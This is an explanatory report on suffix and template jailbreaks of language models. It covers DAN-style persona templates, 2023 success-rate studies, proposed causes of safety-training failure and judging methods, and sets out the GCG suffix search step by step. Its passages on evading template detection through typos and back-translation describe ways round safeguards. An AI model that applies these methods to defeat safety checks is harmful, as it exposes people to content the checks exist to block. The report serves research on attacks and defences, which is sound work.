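# Suffix and template jailbreaks of language models: how they work, why they repeat themselves, and what followed them

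## What a jailbreak is, and what suffixes and templates add to a request

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained language model to answer a request it would refuse if asked plainly. Some jailbreaks disguise the request by translating it, encoding it or spreading it over a long conversation. Two of the earliest and best-known kinds leave the request as it is and add text to it. A jailbreak template is fixed prose with a slot for the request, and it often gives the model a role to play. An adversarial suffix is a short string of tokens, usually unreadable, that a search program chooses for its effect and an attacker places after the request. Templates spread on social media soon after the release of ChatGPT. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the suffix method that many later papers build on. Both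 kinds raise the questions of why text unrelated to a request should change the answer to it, and whether a defence that stops the known examples stops anything else.

### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, written p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ). The software around the model picks a token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it, including the earlier part of the reply. A reply that begins with an apology will probably continue as a refusal, and one with an affirmative opening ("Sure, here is") will probably continue as an answer.

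The probabilities come from training in two stages. In pre-training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers expose a model to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months to produce a base model with broad knowledge. Much of the text comes from the internet, including objectionable material. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, describes a typical sequence in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Developers first fine-tune the base model on a small set of ideal replies. People then compare alternative replies, and a second model learns from their comparisons to predict which reply people would prefer. Finally, developers use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its replies score well with this second model. The last two steps make up reinforcement learning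 from human feedback, or RLHF.

Models learn to refuse in the same way, from examples of declining and rewards for declining. Refusal is therefore a learned tendency to give high probability to certain words in certain contexts, and a jailbreak is a context in which that tendency is weak. The model itself has no separate check that a request must pass, so developers often add a filter that screens its inputs or outputs. A prompt that works on the model alone may fail on a product that includes such a filter, which is one reason success rates from different papers are hard to compare.

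The chat system also wraps the user's message in a longer text before the model reads it, as Zou and colleagues show. The developer's instructions (the system prompt) come first, followed by a marker that opens the user's turn, the message itself, and a marker that opens the model's reply. The markers are called chat-format tokens. Engineers often call the whole arrangement a "chat template", which is easy to confuse with a jailbreak template. The system applies the same chat template for every user, whereas a jailbreak template is prose that an attacker writes inside the user's turn, the only part of the text that an ordinary user controls. A suffix goes at the very end of the same turn, so only chat-format tokens separate it from the first word of the reply. Some interfaces also allow prefilling, in which the user writes the first words of the reply and the model continues from them. Prefilling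 is a different kind of access, and many studies of jailbreak prompts exclude it.

### Attackers, judges and success rates

NIST defines a jailbreak as a "direct prompting attack intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". "Direct" means that the attacker is the user, which excludes indirect prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in a web page or document that the model later reads on someone else's behalf. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives a definition better suited to experiments. If a prompt P asks for something the model has learned to avoid, a jailbreak attack is any attempt to get an on-topic response to P by submitting a modified prompt P′.

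How an attacker finds P′ depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker can read the model's weights and compute gradients, which indicate how a change in the input would move the output probabilities. With black-box access, the attacker sees only inputs and outputs. In practice, papers use "black-box" for different levels of access. Wei and colleagues' black-box attacker has a chat window and cannot change the system prompt or the message history. *TASO* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) also calls its attacker on commercial models black-box, but that attacker receives the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens (up to 20 through OpenAI's interface), which show how close a failed attempt came to succeeding. NIST calls the cases in between "grey-box".

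Finding an attack can require more access to a model than using it. A person can write a template with nothing but a chat window. The standard way of finding a suffix requires gradients, but anyone can paste the finished string into a chat window, even for a model whose weights are secret. The suffix works there only if it transfers, meaning that it succeeds on a model other than the one it was made for.

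Somebody or something must decide whether an attempt succeeded. This judge may be a person, a rule or another model. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a systematic review of jailbreak attacks and defences, write it as a function that takes the model's response and the original harmful request and returns true or false. The original request is the right thing to compare with, they argue, because the jailbreak prompt may have changed the wording beyond recognition. (A few pages later their own definition of the success rate puts the jailbreak prompt in its place, a sign of how loosely the field handles this step.) The attack success rate, or ASR, is then the share of N attempts that the judge counts as harmful compliance:

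ASR = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) / N, where each S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

Judging each S is harder than applying the formula. Wei and colleagues sorted outcomes into refusals, on-topic responses and unclear cases. They did not grade the on-topic responses for accuracy, so their "success" means that the model stopped refusing, whether or not its answer was usable. Judging by fixed rules is cruder. Kim, Na and Choi (2025), in *Beyond Fixed and Dynamic Prompts*, had a model rewrite jailbreak templates and looked for refusals by searching its output for "sorry", "apologize" and "unable". Some of the templates already contained those words, so people had to recheck the doubtful cases.

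An average also doesn't show how successes are spread across requests. An ASR of 50% may mean that half the requests succeed every time, or that every request succeeds half the time. Xu and colleagues therefore propose also reporting the standard deviation of the success rate across requests, which would be about 0.5 in the first case and zero in the second. Of the 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys they compared, 20 assessed attacks by ASR alone.

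### One formula and two special cases

Xu and colleagues write every jailbreak in the same form:

P_j = T(P_harm)

P_harm is the harmful request, T is some transformation, and P_j is the jailbreak prompt that the attacker sends. The form is deliberately roomy, since T may be a translation, a cipher or a complete rewriting by another model. Templates and suffixes are two narrow cases of it. If q stands for the request, a template is a fixed text T with a slot, and T(q) is that text with the slot filled. A suffix s gives q + s, where the plus sign means joining two strings end to end. With a harmless request in place of q, the cases look like this:

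| Case | Form | What the user sends |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | q | Explain how to fold a paper crane. |
| Jailbreak template | T(q) | ‹fixed prose, often several paragraphs› Explain how to fold a paper crane. |
| Adversarial suffix | q + s | Explain how to fold a paper crane. ‹short string of odd tokens› |
| Translation, for contrast | another T | Expliquez comment plier une grue en papier. |

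In the template and suffix rows, the English sentence about the crane appears word for word. Zou and colleagues write that the user's original query is "left intact" when a suffix is added. Templates that people shared online also left the request unchanged. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) studied prompts from JailbreakChat, a website where users posted jailbreaks and voted on them in 2023. The most popular prompt on one day in June of that year ended in a placeholder, which users replaced with their own request, changing nothing else. Piet and colleagues call the fixed part the exploit and the request the payload, terms borrowed from computer security.

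An attacker can also reuse a method of translation or encoding, but unlike a suffix or template, it produces different text for each request. *A Cross-Language Investigation into Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (2024) treats the template as an optional part of a jailbreak prompt, and gives the example of a question that a model recognises as harmful in English but answers when asked in Spanish. Wei and colleagues got GPT-4, as it stood in 2023, to answer requests encoded in Base64, a scheme that turns text into strings of letters, digits and a few symbols.

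Researchers use "template" in different ways. Wang and colleagues use it for any readable text that an attacker derives from the request, including prompts that another model rewrites from scratch. In Xu and colleagues' classification, "template-based" attacks start with ready-made prompts and turn them into hundreds of variants. Kim and colleagues distinguish fixed templates, which have one slot, from dynamic templates, which a model composes around each request. In this report, "template" on its own means a fixed template.

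Templates and suffixes do not add the same thing to a request, and an attacker can combine them as T(q) + s. Wang and colleagues explain why one might, by splitting the chance of success according to how the reply begins. Let A be the replies that open with agreement and B those that open with a refusal:

Pr(success) = Pr(A) × Pr(success | A) + Pr(B) × Pr(success | B)

The second product is small because a reply that opens with a refusal seldom turns into an answer, so the chance of success depends mostly on the first. Optimising a suffix raises Pr(A) directly but does little for the rest of the reply. The reply may open with "Sure" and then drift into irrelevant text or back into a refusal. A template gives directions for the whole reply, which helps raise Pr(success | A), but it has less control over the first few tokens. The equation is correct, but the claim that suffixes and templates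 mainly raise different factors is empirical, and it comes from researchers whose own method alternates between optimising the two. It fits some templates badly, since many hand-written ones, as Wei and colleagues observed, also dictate how the reply must begin.

### Cheap to apply, easy to recognise

Because the request stays intact and the added text does not depend on it, the same text can be reused with any number of requests. An attacker who has a working template needs no skill beyond copying and pasting. The same is true of a universal suffix, one that works on many different requests, however much computation went into finding it. A jailbreak made for a single request cannot be reused this way, and Piet and colleagues give the greater effort it takes per use as a reason to concentrate on general-purpose jailbreaks. They also believe that most jailbreaks seen in the wild are general-purpose,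 but they did not measure this.

Researchers also save effort by reusing templates. Kim and colleagues combined 20 fixed templates with 22 harmful queries to make 440 prompts, so each template appears word for word in 22 of them. A large collection of template jailbreaks can therefore contain few distinct ideas, and some of the repetition these attacks are known for comes from pairing each template with many queries.

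Repetition also helps defenders, because a classifier can easily learn text that recurs across thousands of prompts. Xu and colleagues give recycled patterns as one reason why jailbreaks built on human-designed strategies are easier to detect. Piet and colleagues measured detection on 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries dated between February and December 2023. A detector they trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later, as new ones came into circulation. The setting favoured the detector, because the jailbreaks were human-written, the sampling followed their popularity on the website, and the study assumed an attacker who did not know about the detector and did not try to evade it.

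Their other detector uses the split between exploit and payload. It separates the suspected exploit from the request, attaches it to several questions known to be harmful, and checks whether a model answers them. If the model does, the text counts as a jailbreak, whatever it looks like. This method missed more of the human-written prompts (4.1%, with false alarms on 1% of harmless ones), but it did better on types of jailbreak absent from the training data, including optimised suffixes. It would be of little use against an attack that works for only one request.

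If a jailbreak leaves the request intact, a defender can also look for the request itself, which appears in plain words in the middle of the prompt. But a classifier trained on jailbreaks may not learn to find it. If every example has the same frame, the classifier can score well by recognising the frame, and it may learn nothing about harmful requests in other surroundings.

### The kinds of evidence

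There are six kinds of evidence about these attacks. Prompts collected from forums, websites and chat logs show what people wrote and shared, though popularity is weak evidence that a prompt worked. Attack experiments measure how often a given prompt succeeded against a given model on a given date, according to a given judge. Interpretability research examines a model's internal activations and can show what a suffix or template changes between the request and the reply. It mostly covers open models because it requires white-box access. Literature surveys count which attacks researchers studied and when, which may differ a good deal from what attackers used. Diversity measurements show how much the prompts in a collection differ in wording or in strategy, and a collection can vary widely in one but hardly at all in the other. Defence tests show which attacks a filter or training method stops,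 and these tests are much more informative when the attacker designed the attack to beat that defence.

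## Templates collected from users and tested on models

The first jailbreak templates came from ordinary users of ChatGPT. OpenAI released the chatbot on 30 November 2022, and people began posting ways around its refusals the same day. They shared most of the early ones on Reddit and in invitation-only groups on the chat platform Discord. The best-known template, "Do Anything Now" or DAN, tells ChatGPT to play a character of that name and repeats at length that the character need not follow its developer's rules. In a typical version, the character also loses points whenever it refuses. The earliest example in *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a study of prompts shared online, dates from 8 January 2023. About a month later, variants were appearing in other Reddit forums and on Discord.

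### Two collections and two ways of sorting them

For *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023), Liu, Deng and colleagues gathered 78 templates from JailbreakChat between February and April 2023. Shen and colleagues found 15,140 prompts from December 2022 to December 2023 in three Reddit forums, six Discord groups, three websites and two existing datasets. They counted 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, relying mainly on the tags users had given them.

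The collections overlap. Shen and colleagues' sources include 79 prompts from JailbreakChat, and Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt took four of their test prompts from the same site. Much of what researchers know about early templates therefore comes from one website, which stopped updating after May 2023.

Liu and colleagues sorted their templates by hand. Three of them labelled every template independently, starting from eight patterns in an existing guide, then compared results, revised the list and labelled everything again. They ended with ten patterns in three broad types:

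- Pretending changes the setting of the conversation but still asks the same question, for instance by giving the model a role or describing an imaginary experiment.
- Attention shifting sets a different task, such as continuing a story or predicting what a program would print, and the answer emerges in the course of it.
- Privilege escalation claims that the model is in a special mode where its restrictions do not apply.

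A template can belong to more than one type. Pretending occurs in 76 of the 78 templates, privilege escalation in 14 and attention shifting in 5.

Shen and colleagues instead used a program to group the prompts. It measured the edit distance between every pair (how many insertions, deletions and substitutions turn one text into the other) and linked the pairs that were more than 50% similar. The linked prompts formed 131 groups, which the researchers call communities. Only eleven groups had nine prompts or more. One of these contains the original DAN and its close variants. Another combines a claimed developer mode with instructions to ignore everything said before, and its prompts average 934 tokens, compared with 555 for jailbreak prompts in general.

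Liu and colleagues grouped templates by idea, while the program grouped them by wording. Liu and colleagues would put two role-play prompts with the same plot but different sentences under one pattern, but the program may separate them. Its 131 groups are therefore not 131 different strategies.

### How often the templates worked in 2023

| | Liu and colleagues | Shen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
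| Templates tested | 78 | 55 from the eleven largest groups, plus 129 others on GPT-3.5 |
| Requests | 40, in 8 prohibited areas | 390, in 13 prohibited areas |
| Models | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2, ChatGLM, Dolly, Vicuna |
| GPT-4, plain requests | 29.0% | 44.2% |
| GPT-4, with templates | 74.6% | 68.5% |
| GPT-3.5, with templates | 87.2% | 68.5% |

Both teams tried every combination of template and request five times. Liu and colleagues judged the replies to their 31,200 queries by hand. (Their text gives 87.2% as the rate for GPT-4, but their counts show that it belongs to GPT-3.5.)

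In two of Liu and colleagues' eight areas, political campaigning and high-risk government decisions, GPT-4 answered every request even without a template. Excluding those areas lowers both average response rates, but it lowers the rate for plain requests far more. By the published counts, GPT-4 answered 8 of 150 plain requests (5.3%) in the other six areas and 66.1% of those placed in a template. The templates therefore had a larger effect than it appears from the averages across all eight areas.

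Shen and colleagues' results vary in the same way. GPT-3.5 answered 96.7% of plain requests about political lobbying, and templates reduced this to 89.6%, partly because the model declined tasks that did not fit its assigned character. For illegal activity, it answered 5.3% of plain requests, while the average template raised this to 51.7% and the best one to 100%. Dolly, an open model that had not gone through RLHF, answered 85.7% of plain requests, so templates had little room to raise the rate.

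The templates also varied widely in effectiveness. On GPT-3.5, 15 of the 55 main ones succeeded more than 95% of the time, and five did so on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Most users had written their templates for ChatGPT, but the most effective one on PaLM 2, a Google model, succeeded 91.0% of the time. The average template raised the success rate on that model only from 52.8% to 55.5%. Popularity was a poor guide to effectiveness. The 129 templates from smaller groups averaged 64.4% on GPT-3.5, and 16 of them passed 95%.

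Neither study establishes which features made a template strong. In Liu and colleagues' study, templates that simulate a jailbreak ranked first at 93.5%, and templates that ask the model to work through a program ranked last at 69.0%. Judging by the number of attempts, each of these figures rests on only two templates. Shen and colleagues found that longer prompts did slightly better, but the correlation (0.156) was not statistically significant.

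### How the templates stopped working

Shen and colleagues repeated their test on three versions of GPT-3.5. The average success rate of the main templates was 68.5% on the March 2023 version, 67.1% on the June version and 10.3% on the November version. Plain requests succeeded about 41% of the time on all three, so by November a request in a well-known template was much less likely to get an answer than a plain one.

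The November version also refused to say what 1 + 1 is when the researchers put the question inside the templates that no longer worked, so it was reacting to the template rather than the request. The researchers suspected that OpenAI had added an unannounced safeguard against known jailbreaks. Earlier in 2023, Wei and colleagues had found that Claude v1.3, an Anthropic model, refused a harmless test question when it came inside a role-play template.

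Such a safeguard depends on the template staying recognisable. When Shen and colleagues introduced typing errors into 10% of the words, the best template's success rate on the November version rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. Translating templates into Chinese and back raised the average success rate from 10.3% to 34.4%. Finding a version that beat the original usually took fewer than ten tries.

Users were revising their templates too. Liu and colleagues compared four versions of DAN and found that version 5.0 succeeded in 93 of 200 attempts and version 9.0 in all 200. They attribute the difference to OpenAI's efforts to block older versions, which drove users to write new ones. This is plausible, but their data are a weak test of it, because versions 5.0, 7.0 and 8.6 all have the same date, and version 7.0 already succeeded in 196 attempts.

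Later researchers have mostly treated the old templates as history or as raw material. Kim and colleagues wrote in 2025 that hand-written templates "quickly became obsolete as models were updated", and took their own 20 fixed templates from Liu and colleagues' 78. Programs such as AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer alter existing templates automatically. The underlying ideas have lasted longer than the wording. *TERM*, a 2026 paper on defences by Dang, Zhang and colleagues, still lists role-play among the main kinds of attack and describes Chimera, a 2026 method that combines different jailbreak techniques in one prompt. The success rates above were measured on models from 2023 and can't be used to estimate how well those templates would work on current ones.

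### Two proposed causes

Wei and colleagues offered the explanation that later papers most often repeat. They proposed that safety training fails in two ways.

They call the first one "competing objectives". A chat model learns to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make the first two conflict with the third. For example, an opening instruction tells the model to begin its reply with an affirmative phrase. The instruction looks harmless, and training penalises refusing harmless instructions, so the model complies and then tends to answer the harmful request.

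Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the training objective itself. OpenAI published the objective for InstructGPT, an earlier model on which, they say, GPT-4 is based. In outline it is:

objective = reward for preferred replies − β × (divergence from the base model) + γ × (fit to pre-training text)

The weights β and γ set how strongly training keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. Developers include the terms they multiply to preserve the model's abilities, but this means training never optimises for safety alone. Wei and colleagues conclude that a larger model trained the same way would have the same weakness.

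The second cause is mismatched generalisation. Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a form of input in which it never learned to refuse. The main example is Base64, which GPT-4 learned in pre-training, though its safety training probably included few harmful requests encoded that way. Larger models may be more vulnerable to this because they understand more forms of input that safety training missed.

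To test these ideas, they tried 30 jailbreak methods on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 with 32 harmful requests, drawn from the two developers' own safety testing, and labelled the replies by hand. For some methods they also ran a version with the supposedly active part changed. The results for GPT-4 were:

| What the prompt adds | Proposed cause | Success | Success of the altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
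| Nothing (plain request) | – | 3% | – |
| An instruction to open with agreement | Competing objectives | 22% | 6% with a neutral greeting |
| Rules against the usual words of refusal | Competing objectives | 25% | 0% with the rules reversed |
| A detailed persona (AIM, from JailbreakChat) | Competing objectives | 75% | – |
| Base64 for both request and reply | Mismatched generalisation | 34% | 9% with only the request encoded |

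The altered prompts are the best evidence in the study because each changes only one part of the original. But with only 32 requests, the difference between 22% and 6% is seven successes against two, which could be due to chance. Reversing the rules about refusal had a clearer effect, reducing successes from eight to none.

AIM has no altered version to compare it with, so its classification in the table is based on reading the prompt. Like DAN, it gives detailed instructions for playing a character and specifies how each reply must begin. Both features are consistent with competing objectives.

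Comparing models gives some support to the second cause. Base64 succeeded on only 3% of requests with GPT-3.5, and 91% of the model's replies were unclear because it could not handle the encoding. AIM, by contrast, succeeded more often with GPT-3.5 (97%) than with GPT-4 (75%). An encoding is useful to an attacker only if the model can read it, a limit that doesn't apply to a persona in plain English.

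Prompts that combined several techniques succeeded most often. One joined an opening instruction, rules against refusal, Base64 and several constraints on style and format, and it succeeded on 94% of the original 32 requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude. It succeeded on 93% and 87% of another 317 requests, which GPT-4 had generated and the researchers had not seen while designing their attacks. For each of the original 32 requests, at least one method worked on each model.

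Claude's results complicate the account. AIM failed on all 32 requests, as did two of the other three JailbreakChat templates; the remaining one worked on 9%. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play. If so, targeted training was enough to defeat most of these persona templates, even though the conflict between objectives was presumably still there. Persona templates may therefore also have depended on a gap in what safety training covered. Both causes may then apply to the same prompt, so sorting prompts between them is partly a matter of judgement.

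Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their confirmation is indirect, because OpenAI and Anthropic publish neither the weights nor the training data of these models. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two causes a prominent hypothesis and the specific reasons for failure "insufficiently understood". *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) concentrates on mismatched generalisation. It argues that safety training overfits to the attacks it includes, and tests this by combining techniques that a model resists one at a time. A successful combination would fit that argument but would not rule out competing objectives, because several instructions together may also work against refusal more strongly than one does.

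### Refusals avoided and answers obtained

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that many published success rates count replies that do not refuse but are useless. They first tried to reproduce a report that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked 43% of the time on GPT-4. Most of the replies were vague or incoherent. One had looked like bomb-making instructions in a shortened quotation, but the full text contained nothing usable.

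They built a test called StrongREJECT with 313 requests that major developers' models refuse and that have specific, checkable answers. A language model then grades each reply:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

The grader marks "refused" as 1 or 0 and rates how specific and how convincing the reply is from 1 to 5. The program rescales those two ratings to between 0 and 1. A reply that complies but earns 2 for being specific and 3 for being convincing scores (0.25 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.38. An automatic search for refusal phrases would count the same reply as a full success.

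To compare judges, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 replies to 60 of the requests, produced with 17 jailbreak methods on four models. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for words of refusal overestimated success by 0.48 on average. It also tended to rank the methods in the wrong order, and its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human one. A model prompted only to check for refusal overestimated success by 0.35. StrongREJECT's grader and HarmBench, another judge published at about the same time, were each off by 0.01. The cruder judges' errors probably look especially large here because so many of the replies were poor, and a judge that counts any non-refusal as a success is wrong most often on poor replies.

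Souly and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the jailbreaks themselves. In two further experiments, models were significantly worse at responding to prompts that had been rewritten using jailbreak methods. An attacker may therefore get past the refusal but receive a worse answer than the model could otherwise give.

The objection affects the template studies to different degrees. Wei and colleagues measured only refusal, though they remark that the answers often seemed informative, and their comparisons between original and altered prompts are still evidence of what removes a refusal. Liu and colleagues asked whether a reply broke the rules for its topic, which a vague reply can do. Shen and colleagues set a stricter standard. For example, they did not count explaining what a botnet is as telling the user how to build one. That makes their best results harder to dismiss. But they tested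 six models with 107,250 prompts each, which makes over 600,000 replies. That is too many for people to have read them all, so the rates also depend on how well some automatic procedure applied the standard.

Jailbreaks worked less well in Souly and colleagues' own trial than in the tests of either collection. They tried 17 methods, including templates from JailbreakChat and techniques from Wei and colleagues, and few worked on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or Llama 2. To get enough harmful replies to rate, they had to add Dolphin, a model trained to remove its safety behaviour. Stricter grading may account for much of the difference, but they also used a later version of GPT-4 than Shen and colleagues did and excluded requests that models readily answer. The high average success rates reported in 2023 are therefore weak evidence of how much useful help templates gave. There is better evidence that the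 strongest templates got substantive answers from the models of early 2023, since Shen and colleagues found success rates near 100% even on topics where plain requests almost always failed.

### What people shared and what they did with it

The collections are most reliable as a record of how people shared jailbreaks. Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' data, 632 did so only once, while 28 kept revising and posting them for more than 100 days. The most active account, on Discord, shared 36 prompts over 250 days, targeting GPT-3.5 first and then GPT-4 and Google's Bard as they were released. Templates usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached prompt-sharing websites an average of 23 days later. From September 2023, most new templates came from those websites.

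None of these findings measures misuse. Jailbreaks made up 9.3% of the prompts that Shen and colleagues collected, but the researchers chose sources where people post prompts to share, some of them devoted to jailbreaking. Neither collection records how often anyone used a template or what request they put in the slot. Many users may only have wanted to see whether a template worked.

The record also leaves out prompts that people kept private. One family of templates took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit, and Shen and colleagues found posts asking members not to share it, so that OpenAI would not notice it. Failed prompts are probably missing too, since people have little reason to copy a prompt that doesn't work. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) avoids some of this selection by studying 92 people as they wrote jailbreak prompts, though its participants are not a representative sample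 of attackers either.

Collections are even less useful for explaining why a template worked. All but two of Liu and colleagues' templates involve pretending, so their data cannot show how much pretending contributes. A long DAN prompt contains a persona, a scoring game, a required opening and repeated orders not to refuse, and a success rate for the whole prompt does not separate their effects.

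## Suffixes found by optimisation

An adversarial suffix, unlike a template, comes from a search with one stated goal, so researchers know exactly what they selected it for. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, changes the suffix one token at a time, looking for changes that make the model more likely to begin its reply with agreement.

### The target and the loss

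A search needs a number to reduce, and Zou and colleagues based theirs on how likely the model was to begin its reply with an affirmative opening that repeats the request. For a request to explain how to fold a paper crane, the target would be "Sure, here is how to fold a paper crane". They left the rest of the reply open, expecting that a model that begins this way will usually go on to answer. One particular harmful text would have been a more limited target, because most requests have many possible answers, the model may be more likely to give a different one, and the text would suit only one request.

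The target repeats the request so that the search doesn't settle on a suffix that changes the request. If the target were "Sure" alone, a suffix that meant "never mind, tell me a joke" could succeed, because the model would agree before telling a joke.

The loss measures how improbable the target is:

L = −log p(target | prompt)

The prompt here is everything the model reads before it replies, including the suffix and the chat-format tokens. Since the probabilities of the target's tokens multiply, the loss is a sum with one term for each token:

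L = −log p(t₁ | prompt) − log p(t₂ | prompt, t₁) − log p(t₃ | prompt, t₁, t₂) − …

Suppose a target has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.01, 0.8 and 0.9. The loss is about 4.9 (using natural logarithms), and the first token accounts for 4.6 of it. Raising the first probability to 0.5 would reduce the loss to about 1.0 if the other two stayed the same.

Real searches show a similar imbalance. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, tracked the loss at several positions in the target and found that the first token was the main difficulty. Once the model has started to agree, the rest of the target is easier to produce. They therefore searched first for a suffix that produced the first token, then for one that produced the whole target. With the same total of 500 steps, this raised the success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat,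 an open model from Meta, from 19.5% to 39.0%.

A low loss still does not guarantee a harmful answer, because the loss covers only the answer's opening. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) optimised one suffix over 25 requests for each of three open models. The two Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, agreed to the requests but wrote about something else, such as Marvel characters or fitness tips, much like the joke in the example above. On StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1, their replies to the training requests averaged 0.049 and 0.026. The suffix for Llama-3.1-8B worked better, averaging 0.28 on requests outside the training set.

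### Why the search works by swapping tokens

Gradient descent, the usual way to reduce a loss, makes many small changes to continuous quantities. It suits attacks on image classifiers because a program can make a pixel slightly brighter. Tokens are entries in a fixed list, so a program can replace one with another but can't change one slightly.

A language model converts each token into a vector of numbers, called an embedding. An attacker who has the model's weights can adjust those vectors directly, which Zou and colleagues found easy. But the adjusted vectors usually don't correspond to actual tokens, so they can't be entered into public chat interfaces, which accept only text. Zou and colleagues also tested two earlier optimisers, PEZ and GBDA, that work with continuous quantities and then convert the result into tokens. Neither succeeded on more than 11% of requests in any test on a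 single model.

GCG keeps to real tokens throughout and uses the gradient only for advice. It represents the token at each position as a list of zeros as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 at the entry for the current token. The model's calculations also work for values between 0 and 1, so the program can compute how the loss would respond to a small increase in any entry. If g_a and g_b are these gradients for the current token a and a possible replacement b, the estimated change in the loss from swapping them is

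change in L ≈ g_b − g_a

Since g_a is the same for every replacement at that position, the most promising tokens are those with the most negative g_b. The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly from one token to the other, which it generally doesn't, so the program has to check the promising swaps by running the model on them.

In the 2023 experiments, the suffix had 20 tokens and each step went as follows:

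1. The program computes the gradient for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the suffix.
2. At each position, it shortlists the 256 tokens with the best estimates.
3. It makes 512 copies of the suffix and changes one token in each, choosing the position at random and the new token at random from that position's shortlist.
4. It runs the model on all 512 copies, computes their actual losses and keeps the copy with the lowest.

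The last step makes the method "greedy". In the algorithm as Zou and colleagues wrote it, the program keeps the best copy even when it is worse than the previous step's suffix, so the loss can occasionally rise.

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size of the search is:

| Quantity | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Possible suffixes of 20 tokens | 32,000²⁰ | about 10⁹⁰ |
| Single swaps from one suffix | 20 × 32,000 | 640,000 |
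| Swaps left on the shortlists | 20 × 256 | 5,120 |
| Swaps evaluated at each step | – | 512 |
| Evaluations in 500 steps | 500 × 512 | 256,000 |

Evaluating every possible swap at all 500 steps would take 320 million runs of the model, 1,250 times as many as the program uses. The program tests a tiny fraction of the possible suffixes, so it can succeed only if effective suffixes are fairly common or if a series of single swaps usually leads to one.

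### AutoPrompt, the predecessor

Most of this procedure existed three years before GCG. In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) studied what language models learn in pre-training, using models that fill in a blank. In one experiment, they searched for a few "trigger" tokens to put between a film review and the blank, so that the model would fill it with a word matching the reviewer's opinion. The best trigger for a model called RoBERTa was the apparent nonsense "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". With it, RoBERTa classified 91.4% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for a prompt that the researchers had written in plain English.

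AutoPrompt also shortlists tokens by gradient and chooses among them by running the model, but it considers replacements at only one position per step, while GCG considers every position at once. Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same shortlist length and the same 512 evaluations per step. With those settings, AutoPrompt has at most 256 distinct swaps to choose from at each step, while GCG has up to 5,120. This much narrower choice may explain part of GCG's advantage over AutoPrompt.

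### One suffix for many requests

To make a universal suffix, the program adds up the losses for several requests. If s is the suffix and L_j,m is the loss for request j on model m, it minimises

L_total(s) = Σ_j Σ_m L_j,m(s)

Each request keeps its own target, which repeats that request. The program limits each request's gradient to the same length, so that no single request dominates, then adds up the gradients to make the shortlists. It adds up the losses to choose among the candidates. It keeps a swap only if the swap helps across the whole set of requests, which favours suffixes that do not depend on the wording of one request.

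Zou and colleagues got better results when they optimised the suffix for one request first, then added another each time the suffix worked on all the requests so far. Optimising a suffix against several models at once is simple when they share a tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, because the same entry in each model's gradient then refers to the same token.

Searching for a universal suffix takes more computation. With 25 requests and two models, the 256,000 candidates could require up to 12.8 million runs. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) adapted GCG to prompt injection and timed it on a single data-centre GPU. Finding a string for one task took about 1.5 hours, and finding a universal string, optimised over 18 pairs of tasks, took about 21.9 hours.

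### Results on open models

Zou and colleagues wrote a benchmark called AdvBench, with 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful requests. In the string test, the model had to produce one exact text, and the optimised tokens made up the whole prompt. In the request test, they counted any reasonable attempt to comply as a success, which sometimes required human judgement. They attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B, an open model trained on ChatGPT's responses. For the universal test, they optimised one suffix on 25 requests and tried it on 100 others.

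| Test | Vicuna-7B, GCG | Vicuna-7B, AutoPrompt | Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG | Llama-2-7B-Chat, AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact strings | 88% | 25% | 57% | 3% |
| Requests, one suffix each | 99% | 95% | 56% | 45% |
| Universal suffix, 25 training requests | 100% | 96% | 88% | 36% |
| Universal suffix, 100 held-out requests | 98% | 98% | 84% | 35% |

On Vicuna, AutoPrompt did as well as GCG on held-out requests, so the older method was already enough for a model with weak defences. GCG did better on Llama 2 and at eliciting exact strings, where the search is harder. Its universal suffixes worked almost as well on held-out requests as on the 25 training requests, so they had not simply adapted to particular wordings, though all the requests came from the same benchmark.

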